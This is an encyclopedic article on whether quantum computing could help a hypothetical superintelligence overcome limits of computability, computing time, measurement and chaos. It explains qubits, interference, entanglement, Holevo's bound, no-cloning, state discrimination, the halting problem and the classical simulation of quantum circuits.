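# Quantum computing and the limits of artificial superintelligence

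## What a ceiling on superintelligence means, and why quantum computing is brought in

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. Quantum computing is a way of calculating that uses the behaviour of very small physical systems, such as single atoms. For certain problems, it needs far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Some writers on the future of AI suggest that if a superintelligent system runs into limits, a quantum computer may help it overcome them. Whether they are right depends on the limit, because limits are of different kinds and more computing power is relevant to only some of them.

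### Superintelligence and its forms

The concept owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in almost every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. Under this definition, a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which achieve things no individual could but cannot, for instance, hold a conversation in real time.

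In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the reading group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The guide illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with a search for a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others, so they differ much less in what they can achieve in the end than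 in what they can do directly.

The case for quantum computing rests mostly on speed, and researchers dispute how far speed amounts to intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) argued that it does not go far, remarking that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Roman Yampolskiy (2017), also a computer scientist, replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that an Intel 286, a 1980s processor, is too slow for live speech recognition but becomes capable of it if sped up. The two examples are compatible. Speed produces ability when a method exists and only time stands in the way, as with the processor, but nobody has a method that would make a dog a chess player. A quantum computer is useful for a narrower range of problems than a faster processor, because it gains speed only where someone has found a suitable quantum method.

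### Ceilings belong to tasks

A ceiling is a level of performance on a given task that no system can exceed, however intelligent it is. The ceiling may be far above human performance on one task and equal to it on another. For example, an adult who knows tic-tac-toe already plays it perfectly, so even a superintelligence would draw every game against them.

A fair lottery has a ceiling for a different reason. If the organisers draw six numbers out of 49, every ticket has a one in 13,983,816 chance of matching all six, and nothing a player can know beforehand improves that chance. The ceiling depends on what the player is trying to maximise, though. A player who picks combinations that other people avoid has the same chance of winning but a higher expected payout, because they would share any jackpot with fewer winners.

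Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts, call the gap between human performance and the ceiling "headroom". In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), they write that a task has little headroom if people already do it almost perfectly, or if it is so hard that even a superintelligence could not be very good at it. Many tasks fall between these extremes. Most people play checkers, for example, well below its ceiling, and in 2007 researchers worked out perfect play by computer. Yampolskiy uses checkers to show that improvement at a task can end, since no further intelligence can better a perfect game.

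To find ceilings, Heninger and Johnson imagine a system with any amount of cognitive ability, memory and computing power, limited only by the laws of physics. If that system cannot do something, no weaker system can. This method needs no forecast of how AI will develop, but a ceiling it proves may be too high to matter. Yampolskiy grants that physical and theoretical limits to intelligence exist, but thinks they may lie so far above anything people could build that a rapidly improving AI would show no sign of them. It therefore matters where each limit lies as well as whether it exists.

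### Four limits

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and was vast enough to analyse these data. He wrote that the future would be as plain to it as the past. Four separate limits stand in the way of having such complete data and the capacity to analyse them.

Computability limits what any step-by-step procedure can work out, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Computing time limits what a machine can work out before the answer stops being useful. Many questions have a method that would certainly succeed but would take longer than the universe has existed.

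Measurement and chaos both limit forecasts. Every instrument has finite precision, and even with perfect instruments, quantum mechanics would prevent anyone from knowing both the position and the momentum of a particle with complete accuracy. In a chaotic system, such as the weather or a pinball table, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so a forecast from slightly wrong data eventually becomes useless. Heninger and Johnson note that reducing the initial error therefore brings only logarithmic returns, so every tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

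Computers work on information they already have. More computing power can directly ease limits on computing time, and an exotic machine that went beyond what ordinary computers can compute, if one is possible, would ease limits on computability. No computer can supply a measurement that nobody has made. In forecasting a chaotic system, a better computer can shrink the errors that come from rounding and approximation in the calculation, but not those that come from imprecise instruments, outside disturbances and the random motion of atoms. A superintelligence might use its computers to design a better instrument, but that instrument would still be subject to the limits on measurement.

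### Polynomial and exponential growth

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by asking how the number of steps grows as the input gets longer. Let *n* stand for the length of the input, say the number of cities on a delivery route or the number of entries in a list. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, give or take a constant factor. It is exponential if *n* stands in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ, where each additional item doubles the work. For a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

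| Input length *n* | Time for *n*² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Better hardware hardly changes the right-hand column. Suppose engineers build a machine a thousand times faster. In the same time as before, it can handle an input about 32 times as long with the *n*² method, but only ten items longer with the 2ⁿ method, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Walsh makes essentially this argument against the expectation that exponentially improving machines will overcome all problems. When a method's running time grows exponentially with the length of the input, exponential progress in hardware lets it handle only a few more items every decade.

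Most of the discussion concerns two classes of problem, P and NP. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of 100 add up to exactly a given total. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, and trying them one after another would take at least the 40 trillion years in the table. But checking a single selection takes fewer than 100 additions, so the problem is in NP. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving the problem again.

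Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, but the question was still open in late 2026. It matters in practice because many scheduling, routing and design problems are NP-complete, as is the adding-up problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial method for any one of them would yield a polynomial method for everything in NP.

The time needed to try every possibility doesn't establish a ceiling, because a faster method may exist. These classes also describe only the worst case. Walsh concedes that much of AI consists of rules of thumb that handle practical instances of problems that are intractable in the worst case. He adds that there are limits to how good these rules can be, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems well, even approximately.

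### How quantum computing entered the argument

Bostrom's argument in his 1998 paper concerns ordinary hardware, although later commentators have credited the paper with tying the arrival of superintelligence to quantum technology. He estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and noted that the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹². Extrapolating with Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two, he calculated that machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He trusted the law to hold for only about fifteen more years and described several ways of prolonging it, including new materials, stacked chips and large numbers of processors in parallel. The connection to quantum technology is half a sentence in a note to this discussion, where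 he added that in the longer term one must also consider molecular nanotechnology "and maybe quantum computing".

Bostrom's forecast does not depend on that note. He also thought it implausible that the brain uses quantum effects in its higher functions, a suggestion he attributed to Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose among others, and he assumed throughout that such effects do not matter for modelling the brain at a high level. In a 2005 postscript he recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L, a conventional supercomputer, had passed his lower estimate.

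Ben Goertzel, a researcher in general-purpose AI, was just as tentative in 2013. He expected a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, and listed the technologies that would contribute to it: genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics, brain-computer interfaces, new computing hardware "and maybe quantum computing". He gave the leading role to artificial general intelligence, software that can cope with unpredictable situations. He thought such software was near because of the power of existing computers and networks, better algorithms, robots and virtual worlds, progress in cognitive science, and the ease of collaborating over the internet. He did not include quantum computing among his reasons.

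Bostrom and Goertzel treated quantum computers as one of several possible sources of extra computing power. Yampolskiy made a much stronger claim, that quantum computing removes limits. Walsh had argued that computational complexity would hold back any thinking machine unless it went beyond traditional models of computation. Yampolskiy replied that most such limits are a problem only for current models, "avoided by switching to different paradigms of computation such as quantum computing". He also suggested hypercomputation, which means computing things that no ordinary computer can compute. The passage is essentially unchanged in the version of his paper that the journal *Information* published in 2018 and the collection *AI and the Singularity* reprints.

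Yampolskiy says Walsh "correctly" makes this point, but it goes well beyond what Walsh wrote. Walsh allowed for an exception with the word "unless", but he did not say that it covers most limits, and he did not mention quantum computers in that passage. The claim also fits poorly with the rest of Yampolskiy's paper. Quoting his earlier work, he says that software needs hardware, even if the hardware is quantum, and that no future kind of hardware will overcome the resulting theoretical limits. He accepts that undecidable problems will remain undecidable, which leaves little for hypercomputation to do. He also offers no quantum method for any particular problem, so the word "most" is unsupported. One philosophical reply to claims of this type is that quantum computers cannot compute anything that ordinary computers cannot, but that reply concerns only computability and leaves open how much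 computing time they might save.

In 2026, AI systems running on ordinary chips proved major mathematical results that had been open for decades, so this kind of performance does not require a quantum computer.

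## What a qubit holds and what a measurement reveals

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. A qubit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, such as two energy levels of an atom, and physicists write these states as |0⟩ and |1⟩. An ordinary bit is always in one of its two states. The general state of a qubit is

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩,

where α and β, the amplitudes, are complex numbers. A complex number has the form *a* + *b*i, in which i is the square root of −1, and its squared size is *a*² + *b*². Someone who measures the qubit sees 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², a rule that bears the name of the physicist Max Born. Since one of the two outcomes must occur, the squared sizes add up to 1. If neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition.

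*Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (Watrous, 2025) gives the example of a qubit with α = (1 + 2i)/3 and β = −2/3. The squared size of α is (1² + 2²)/9 = 5/9 and that of β is 4/9, so 0 comes up in five measurements out of nine on average. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that matches the outcome, so measuring again gives the same result. The original α and β are lost, and the experimenter is left with a single bit. In principle, the decimal digits of α could encode an encyclopaedia, but nobody could read them back.

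Watrous traces every advantage of quantum computers to two differences between amplitudes and probabilities. Amplitudes may be negative or complex, and their squared sizes, rather than the amplitudes themselves, add up to 1. The minus signs matter because they let amplitudes cancel.

### Superposition is different from ignorance

A qubit in an equal superposition differs from a fair coin that has been flipped and hidden under a cup. An onlooker would put the coin's chance of heads at one half, but the coin is already heads or tails, and lifting the cup changes only what the onlooker knows. An experiment with two identical operations shows why a qubit can't be described this way.

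The operation is a Hadamard gate, which acts on the two basic states as follows:

- |0⟩ becomes (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2
- |1⟩ becomes (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

Measuring either result gives 0 or 1 with equal chance, since squaring removes the minus sign. Like all quantum gates, the Hadamard gate is linear, which means it acts on each term of a superposition separately and the results add up.

Now apply the gate twice to |0⟩. The first gate produces (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The second acts on both terms and produces

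½(|0⟩ + |1⟩) + ½(|0⟩ − |1⟩) = |0⟩.

Two routes lead to the outcome 0, each with amplitude ½, and these amplitudes add up to 1. The two routes to the outcome 1 have amplitudes ½ and −½, which cancel. Because of this adding and cancelling, called interference, the final measurement always gives 0.

If the experimenter also measures the qubit between the gates, the final result changes. The extra measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal chance and leaves the qubit in |0⟩ or |1⟩. The second gate turns either of these into an equal superposition, so the final result is 0 or 1 with equal chance. This happens whether or not anyone reads the result of the extra measurement.

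No way of shaking a coin behaves like this. Suppose a shake turns heads into an even chance of heads or tails, and two such shakes always bring heads back. The coin will sometimes show heads after the first shake, and the second shake would then have to leave it on heads every time. That contradicts the even chance. Looking at the coin between shakes would also not change the final odds, whereas measuring the qubit between the two operations does.

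Physicists can do the same experiment with a single photon in a Mach–Zehnder interferometer. A half-silvered mirror puts the photon into a superposition of two paths, and a second mirror of the same kind recombines them. If the paths have the same optical length, the photon always arrives at the same detector. If a device records which path the photon took, it is equally likely to arrive at either detector. *Quantum Algorithms Revisited* (Cleve, Ekert and colleagues, 1998) treats quantum computers as interferometers for many particles, with logic gates in place of the mirrors.

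The two-gate experiment rules out the simplest hidden-fact picture, in which the qubit is already 0 or 1 between the gates, we don't know which, and each gate acts on that value alone. It does not rule out every picture with hidden facts. *Why interference phenomena do not capture the essence of quantum theory* (Catani, Leifer and colleagues, 2021) constructs a theory in which every system always has a definite particle-like property and a definite wave-like property, but nobody can know both at once, much as Heisenberg's uncertainty relation prevents exact knowledge of both position and momentum.

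A simple model of this type reproduces the experiment. The qubit carries a hidden value and a hidden sign, the experimenter initially knows only the value, and the gate swaps the two. After one gate the value looks random, and after two it returns to its original value. A measurement between the gates randomizes the sign, so the final result is random.

The physicists Jonte Hance and Sabine Hossenfelder disputed the argument, and Catani and colleagues defended it in a 2022 reply. Their theory does not reproduce all of quantum mechanics, and they do not offer it as a true account of nature. But it does show that interference in a single system is not enough to rule out hidden values. The additional evidence comes from experiments on pairs of qubits.

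### How interference produces an answer

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch posed a problem that shows how interference can help a computer. A function *f* takes one bit and returns one bit. A computer can learn about *f* only by submitting an input to a sealed box, and each use of the box counts as one query. The task is to decide whether *f*(0) and *f*(1) are equal. An ordinary computer needs two queries, because knowing one value doesn't reveal the other, but a quantum computer needs only one.

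In its modern form the algorithm starts with a qubit in |0⟩ and a Hadamard gate, which gives the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The query then multiplies the amplitude of |0⟩ by −1 if *f*(0) = 1, and the amplitude of |1⟩ by −1 if *f*(1) = 1. A second Hadamard gate combines the two amplitudes. The outcome 0 gets half their sum (leaving out the factor 1/√2, which the gate has absorbed), and the outcome 1 gets half their difference:

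| *f*(0) | *f*(1) | Signs after the query | Final amplitude of 0 | Final amplitude of 1 | Measurement gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +, + | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −, − | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | +, − | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −, + | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The measurement gives 0 if the values are equal and 1 if they differ, and it is never wrong.

The minus signs come from a second qubit, which the box flips whenever *f* of the input is 1. The algorithm prepares this qubit in the state (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Flipping it swaps the two terms, which multiplies the state by −1. The second qubit therefore stays as it was, and the minus sign ends up on the corresponding term of the first qubit.

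The algorithm shows whether *f*(0) and *f*(1) agree, but not the value of either. In the first two rows of the table, the qubit ends in |0⟩ and −|0⟩, which no measurement can distinguish because the overall sign has no effect on the results.

Deutsch and Richard Jozsa extended the idea to functions *f* of *n* bits that are guaranteed to be either constant or balanced (0 for exactly half of the inputs and 1 for the other half). One query on an equal superposition of all 2ⁿ inputs gives each input a plus or minus sign. The final gates make the amplitude of the all-zeros outcome equal to the average of these signs. That average is 1 or −1 if *f* is constant and exactly 0 if it is balanced, so one measurement is enough to tell which it is.

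An ordinary computer may need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 queries to be certain of the answer, which is over 500 million for *n* = 30. But Watrous points out that it will be right more than 99.9% of the time if it tests 11 random inputs and checks whether the results are all the same.

### Why a quantum computer does not try every answer at once

A single query in the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm acts on all 2ⁿ inputs, so there is some truth in the popular explanation that a quantum computer tries every possible answer at once. The mistake is in the rest of that explanation, which says the computer then reads off the best answer.

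A lock with a 20-bit code has 1,048,576 possible settings. A quantum computer can prepare an equal superposition of all the settings and calculate for each one whether it opens the lock. One term of the resulting state pairs the right code with the result "opens", but that term has an amplitude of 1/1,024, like all the others. A measurement returns one term at random, and the chance that it is the right one is the square of its amplitude, or one in 1,048,576, the same as for a single random guess.

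Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, calls the idea that a quantum computer tries all solutions in parallel the "fundamental misstep" of popular accounts. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, he writes that this idea quickly leads people to think a quantum computer could find the shortest route through a list of cities by trying every route, which almost all experts believe it could not do. According to ChinaTechNews' *Top Chinese Physicist Cautions Against Quantum Computing Hype for AI Models* (2026), a physicist at the University of Science and Technology of China similarly told an audience in Shanghai in September 2026 that quantum computing is not simply parallel computing, because a measurement leaves only one outcome.

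The designer of a useful quantum algorithm has to arrange the signs so that the routes to wrong answers cancel and the routes to right answers reinforce each other, without knowing which answer is right. *On Quantum Algorithms* describes the usual pattern. One set of gates creates a superposition of computational paths, evaluating a function changes the phases along them, and another set of gates recombines them. A phase generalises a plus or minus sign to complex numbers. Grover's algorithm for searching and Shor's algorithm for factoring whole numbers both depend on this kind of interference. It suits Deutsch's problem because interference can reveal relations between the values of *f*, and the answer depends on such a relation. The lock has only one correct code among a million, so a single round of interference gains very little.

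### Entanglement and the number of amplitudes

Two qubits have four joint outcomes, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and their joint state has an amplitude for each. If the qubits are independent, each joint amplitude is the product of the separate ones, so a qubit in *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ and another in *c*|0⟩ + *d*|1⟩ have joint amplitudes *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*.

Some joint states do not split up in this way. Apply a Hadamard gate to the first of two qubits in |00⟩, and then a gate that flips the second qubit whenever the first is 1. The result is

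(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

The outcome 01 has amplitude zero, so *ad* = 0 and either *a* or *d* must be zero. But *ac*, the amplitude of 00, and *bd*, the amplitude of 11, are both 1/√2, so neither *a* nor *d* can be zero. No pair of separate states fits, which means the qubits are entangled.

Each qubit, measured on its own, gives 0 or 1 with equal chance, but the two results always match. That alone is no stranger than finding a left glove in one box and knowing that the other box holds the right one. The CHSH game, which Watrous describes, shows that the qubits can be correlated in ways that the gloves cannot be.

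Two players, Alice and Bob, each receive a random bit as a question and must answer with a bit, without communicating. If both questions are 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise, they win by giving the same answer. If they settle their answers in advance, they can win at most three times out of four. To win in all three cases that require the same answer, Alice's answer to 0 must equal both of Bob's answers, and her answer to 1 must equal Bob's answer to 0. All four answers are then the same, so they lose when both questions are 1. Tossing coins to choose between plans does not help.

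If the players share an entangled pair and each measures their qubit at an angle that depends on the question, they win with probability (2 + √2)/4, or about 85%, which is the most any quantum strategy can achieve. Alain Aspect, John Clauser and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments of this type on entangled photons. These experiments rule out any account in which the particles carry ready-made answers and nothing done to one affects the other. Theories with hidden facts must therefore give something up. Bohmian mechanics, for example, reproduces all the predictions of quantum theory but lets distant particles influence one another instantly. The players cannot use entanglement to send a message, because each sees only random bits until they compare results.

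A set of *n* qubits has 2ⁿ joint outcomes, and an entangled state may need a separate amplitude for each. Fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which would take about 18 petabytes to store at 16 bytes each. Three hundred qubits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

These figures are behind much of the excitement about quantum computing, but they need careful interpretation. It also takes 2ⁿ numbers to list the probabilities for *n* ordinary coins that may be correlated, yet 300 coins do not contain 10⁹⁰ numbers. Whether the amplitudes are more than such a list depends on what someone can do with them.

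### How much anyone can read out

Nobody can use the amplitudes as an enormous memory. The mathematician Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that a receiver can extract at most *n* bits of information from *n* qubits, whatever measurement they choose. Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, but if someone tries to store a 20-bit message in them, the best possible measurement has a one in 1,024 chance of recovering the whole message. Storing ten of the bits in ordinary memory and guessing the other ten gives the same chance.

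A variant of the Deutsch–Jozsa problem reaches this limit exactly. Here *f* depends on a secret string of *n* bits, which the computer has to find. Each ordinary query yields one bit, so an ordinary computer needs *n* queries. A quantum computer runs the Deutsch–Jozsa circuit once and reads the secret from *n* qubits, one bit from each. The limit also holds when a sender and a receiver already share an entangled pair. The sender can then transmit two bits by sending one qubit, but the receiver has to measure both qubits of the pair to read them.

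A memory can be useful even if not everything it holds can be read out, however, and amplitudes let *n* qubits do tasks that *n* ordinary bits cannot. Kretschmer, Grewal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources*, using a 12-qubit register in Quantinuum's trapped-ion computer.

In each run, the machine prepared a randomly chosen state and then made a randomly chosen measurement on it. The aim was to output 12-bit strings that the measurement was especially likely to produce. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect quantum device scores about 1. Over 10,000 runs, the machine averaged 0.427.

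The team proved that a device with ordinary memory would have to carry at least 78 bits from the preparation to the measurement to match that score, or at least 62 bits after a generous allowance for statistical error. They also showed that 382 bits would be enough. The proof does not rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

This is compatible with Holevo's theorem, because each run produced only 12 bits. The 12 qubits had to work for any of a vast number of possible measurements, although the machine could carry out only one of them. An ordinary memory needs more space because it has to hold something useful for each possible measurement.

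Kretschmer and colleagues acknowledge a loophole. They generated the choice of measurement before the machine prepared the state, so a determined sceptic could suppose that the qubits somehow had access to that choice. The advantage is also small so far, and the team designed the task to demonstrate it. However, the advantage would grow quickly with the size of the device, since matching a nearly perfect one with 26 qubits would take at least 1.1 million ordinary bits.

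### Why nobody can copy an unknown state

An experimenter with a million copies of an unknown qubit could measure them in several different ways and estimate α and β quite accurately. But the no-cloning theorem rules out making those copies from a single original. Its proof needs only the linearity of quantum operations.

Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would turn |0⟩ and a blank into |00⟩, and |1⟩ and a blank into |11⟩. Now give it a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. By linearity, the machine acts on each term separately, and the result is

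(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

Two separate copies of the original would instead be in the state

½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩).

These states are different, so the machine has failed. In place of two independent copies it has produced an entangled pair.

The no-cloning theorem still allows some kinds of copying. The machine in the proof copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ perfectly, which is why ordinary data are easy to copy. Other machines can make imperfect copies of unknown states, within known limits. Someone who knows how a state was prepared can also prepare as many more as they like. Watrous adds that ordinary randomness has a counterpart of the theorem. If someone hands over a number between 1 and 10 without saying how they picked it, nobody can use it to draw a second number from the same probability distribution.

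### Telling two similar states apart

Holevo's theorem limits how much information anyone can read from a qubit in general. A related result covers a case in which someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two states, |ψ⟩ and |φ⟩, prepares a qubit in the chosen state, and hands it over. The receiver knows both states and has to determine which one was prepared.

How hard it is to tell two states apart depends on their overlap, written ⟨ψ|φ⟩. When the amplitudes are real numbers, the overlap is the product of the two amplitudes for 0 plus the product of the two amplitudes for 1. Identical states have an overlap of 1. If the overlap is 0, some measurement can distinguish the states every time. For example, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 have an overlap of ½ − ½ = 0. Measuring either state directly gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, but applying a Hadamard gate before measuring turns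 the first state into |0⟩ and the second into |1⟩.

For overlaps in between, the best possible chance of a correct guess is

½(1 + √(1 − |⟨ψ|φ⟩|²)).

Qiu and Li (2008), in *Minimum-error discrimination of quantum states*, credit this limit to a 1976 work by Carl Helstrom. It can be understood geometrically. States with real amplitudes are arrows of length 1 in a plane, and the overlap is the cosine of the angle θ between two arrows. A measurement is a pair of arrows at right angles, and the probability of each outcome is the squared cosine of the angle between its arrow and the state. The best pair sits symmetrically around the two states, so that each state lies 45° − θ/2 from the arrow for its own outcome. The chance of success is then cos²(45° − θ/2) = ½(1 + sin θ), where sin θ is the square root in the formula. Helstrom showed that no other measurement does better.

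If two states have an overlap of 0.99, no system given a single copy can tell them apart with a chance of success above (1 + √(1 − 0.99²))/2, or about 57%, whatever computer it has.

More copies help, provided that the source prepares the same state each time. For *M* copies, the same formula applies with the overlap raised to the power *M*. *Attainability of quantum state discrimination bounds with collective measurements on finite copies* (2024) gives the formula in this form. For the example it yields:

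| Copies | Combined overlap | Best chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 97% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 99.5% |

*Gaussian Quantum Information* (2011) explains that the optimal measurement generally treats all the copies together as one system. A simpler method is to apply the best single-copy measurement to each copy and take a majority vote. With 100 copies, this is right about 92% of the time in the example. *Demonstration of quantum-limited discrimination of multi-copy pure versus mixed states* (2021) proves that, with many copies, the simpler method's chance of error shrinks at only half the optimal exponential rate, so it needs about twice as many copies to be as reliable as the optimal measurement.

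If two states have an overlap of 1 − ε for small ε, the squared overlap of *M* copies is (1 − ε)²ᴹ, or about e⁻²ᵋᴹ. This stays near 1, and the guess stays close to a coin toss, until *M* is comparable to 1/ε. At *M* = 1/ε, the best chance of guessing correctly is between 96% and 97%, however small ε is. It therefore takes about a million copies to distinguish states with an overlap of 0.999999 with that reliability.

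### What a measurement is

Physicists agree on how to calculate all these probabilities but disagree about what happens when someone makes a measurement. For the centenary of quantum mechanics, *Nature* surveyed more than a thousand researchers and found that their interpretations conflict (Gibney, *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*, 2025). According to CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025), the most widely held view was the Copenhagen interpretation, which puts the act of measurement at the centre of the theory. Next came views on which the quantum state expresses an observer's knowledge or belief, and then the many-worlds interpretation, on which every outcome occurs in its own branch of reality. These interpretations lead to the same experimental predictions, at least with today's technology (The Quantum Insider, *A Century Into Quantum Mechanics, Physicists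 Still Can’t Agree What It Means*, 2025). All of them give even odds when someone measures between two Hadamard gates, and a 57% chance of telling apart two states with an overlap of 0.99 from a single copy. Even if many-worlds is right, a measurement can't simply read off the best of all possible answers, because the observer in each branch sees only one outcome.

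## Whether a quantum computer could compute what no ordinary computer can

Holevo's theorem limits how many bits anyone can get out of a quantum computer, but the answer to a very hard question can be a single bit. There are yes-or-no questions that no ordinary computer can answer, however much time and memory it has. A quantum computer that could answer them would perform hypercomputation, and it might give a superintelligence abilities that no amount of ordinary hardware could.

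### The halting problem

The best-known question of this kind is whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program answers the question only if the program stops. A program still running after a year may stop a second later or never.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose one could, and call it H. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H always outputs either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write a second program, D, which reads the text of a program and uses H to predict what that program would do with its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

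When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H reports that D stops, and it stops if H reports that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the logician Martin Davis formulated the halting problem in the early 1950s. Turing's own proofs concerned closely related problems, such as whether a machine will ever print a particular symbol.

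The theorem rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it finishes, but many cases are easy. Software can already prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. Other cases are very hard. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem will run forever, but proving this took mathematicians more than 350 years. A superintelligence running as a program could settle far more cases than people can, but no method it used could settle all of them.

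Strictly speaking, the theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed memory must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there, so in principle someone could find out which by running it for long enough. But for a machine with a million two-state components, the number of possible states is roughly 1 followed by 300,000 zeros, so the wait could be impractically long.

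### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

Turing reasoned about an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, with a head that moves along an endless tape, reads and writes one symbol at a time, and follows a finite table of rules. He also designed a universal machine that can imitate any other Turing machine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, one part of its tape holds the other machine's rules, and another part records that machine's successive states. The universal machine looks up the rule that applies, writes down the next state and repeats. General-purpose computers run programs in essentially this way.

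The Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing put forward independently in the 1930s, holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight, and that produces a result in a finite number of steps.

The Church–Turing thesis is about human clerks. According to *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025), philosophers traditionally took it to cover whatever a computer can do in principle, but Jack Copeland and others consider that a misunderstanding. On their reading, the thesis does not rule out a machine that uses some physical process no clerk could imitate, and ruling one out requires a claim about physics.

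Researchers have proposed several claims of this type. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes three:

- Turing machines can compute every function that a physical computing device can compute.
- Turing machines can simulate every physical system.
- Turing machines can compute every physical aspect of every system.

Nobody knows whether any of them is true, and the last is the most open to doubt. Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved in 2015 that no general method can determine, from the interactions between a material's particles, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. They constructed model materials that have a gap or lack one depending on whether a particular Turing machine stops. The models are artificial, and it is not known whether the result extends to realistic materials.

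Even so, undecidable questions about physics do not show that nature hypercomputes. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) argues that hypercomputation would require the universe to resolve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. Undecidable questions arise even about an ordinary Turing machine, which anyone can follow one step at a time, because no algorithm can predict in every case whether it will stop.

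### How an ordinary computer simulates a quantum circuit

The question is easier for quantum computers than for physics as a whole, because an ordinary computer can simulate any quantum circuit. The direct method stores all 2ⁿ amplitudes of the *n* qubits and updates them gate by gate. A Hadamard gate, for example, groups the amplitudes into pairs that differ only in the value of one qubit, and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into ((*a* + *b*)/√2, (*a* − *b*)/√2). After the last gate, the program squares the sizes of the amplitudes to get the probabilities, then uses random numbers to pick an outcome with those probabilities. Santos and Bashford-Rogers (2026) note in *Bidirectional Path Integral Monte Carlo Simulation of Quantum Circuits* that memory limits this method to roughly 30 to 50 qubits.

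Another method needs very little memory. A path is a list of definite bit strings that starts with the input, has one string after each layer of gates, and ends with a chosen outcome. The amplitude of a path is the product of the amplitudes of its steps, and the amplitude of the outcome is the sum of the amplitudes of all its paths. In the experiment with two Hadamard gates, each outcome had two paths. The program can add up the paths one at a time, so it needs to store only the circuit, the current path and a running total.

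The drawback is time, because a circuit with *n* qubits and *L* layers has 2ⁿ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ paths. With 10 qubits and 11 layers, that is 2¹⁰⁰ paths, far too many to add up one by one. The direct method simulates the same circuit by updating a list of 1,024 numbers.

An ordinary computer with a polynomial amount of memory can solve every problem that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time, but as far as anyone knows it may need exponential time. Claims that simulating a quantum computer takes an exponential amount of memory are therefore mistaken, as *Space-Efficient Simulation of Quantum Computers* (2008) points out.

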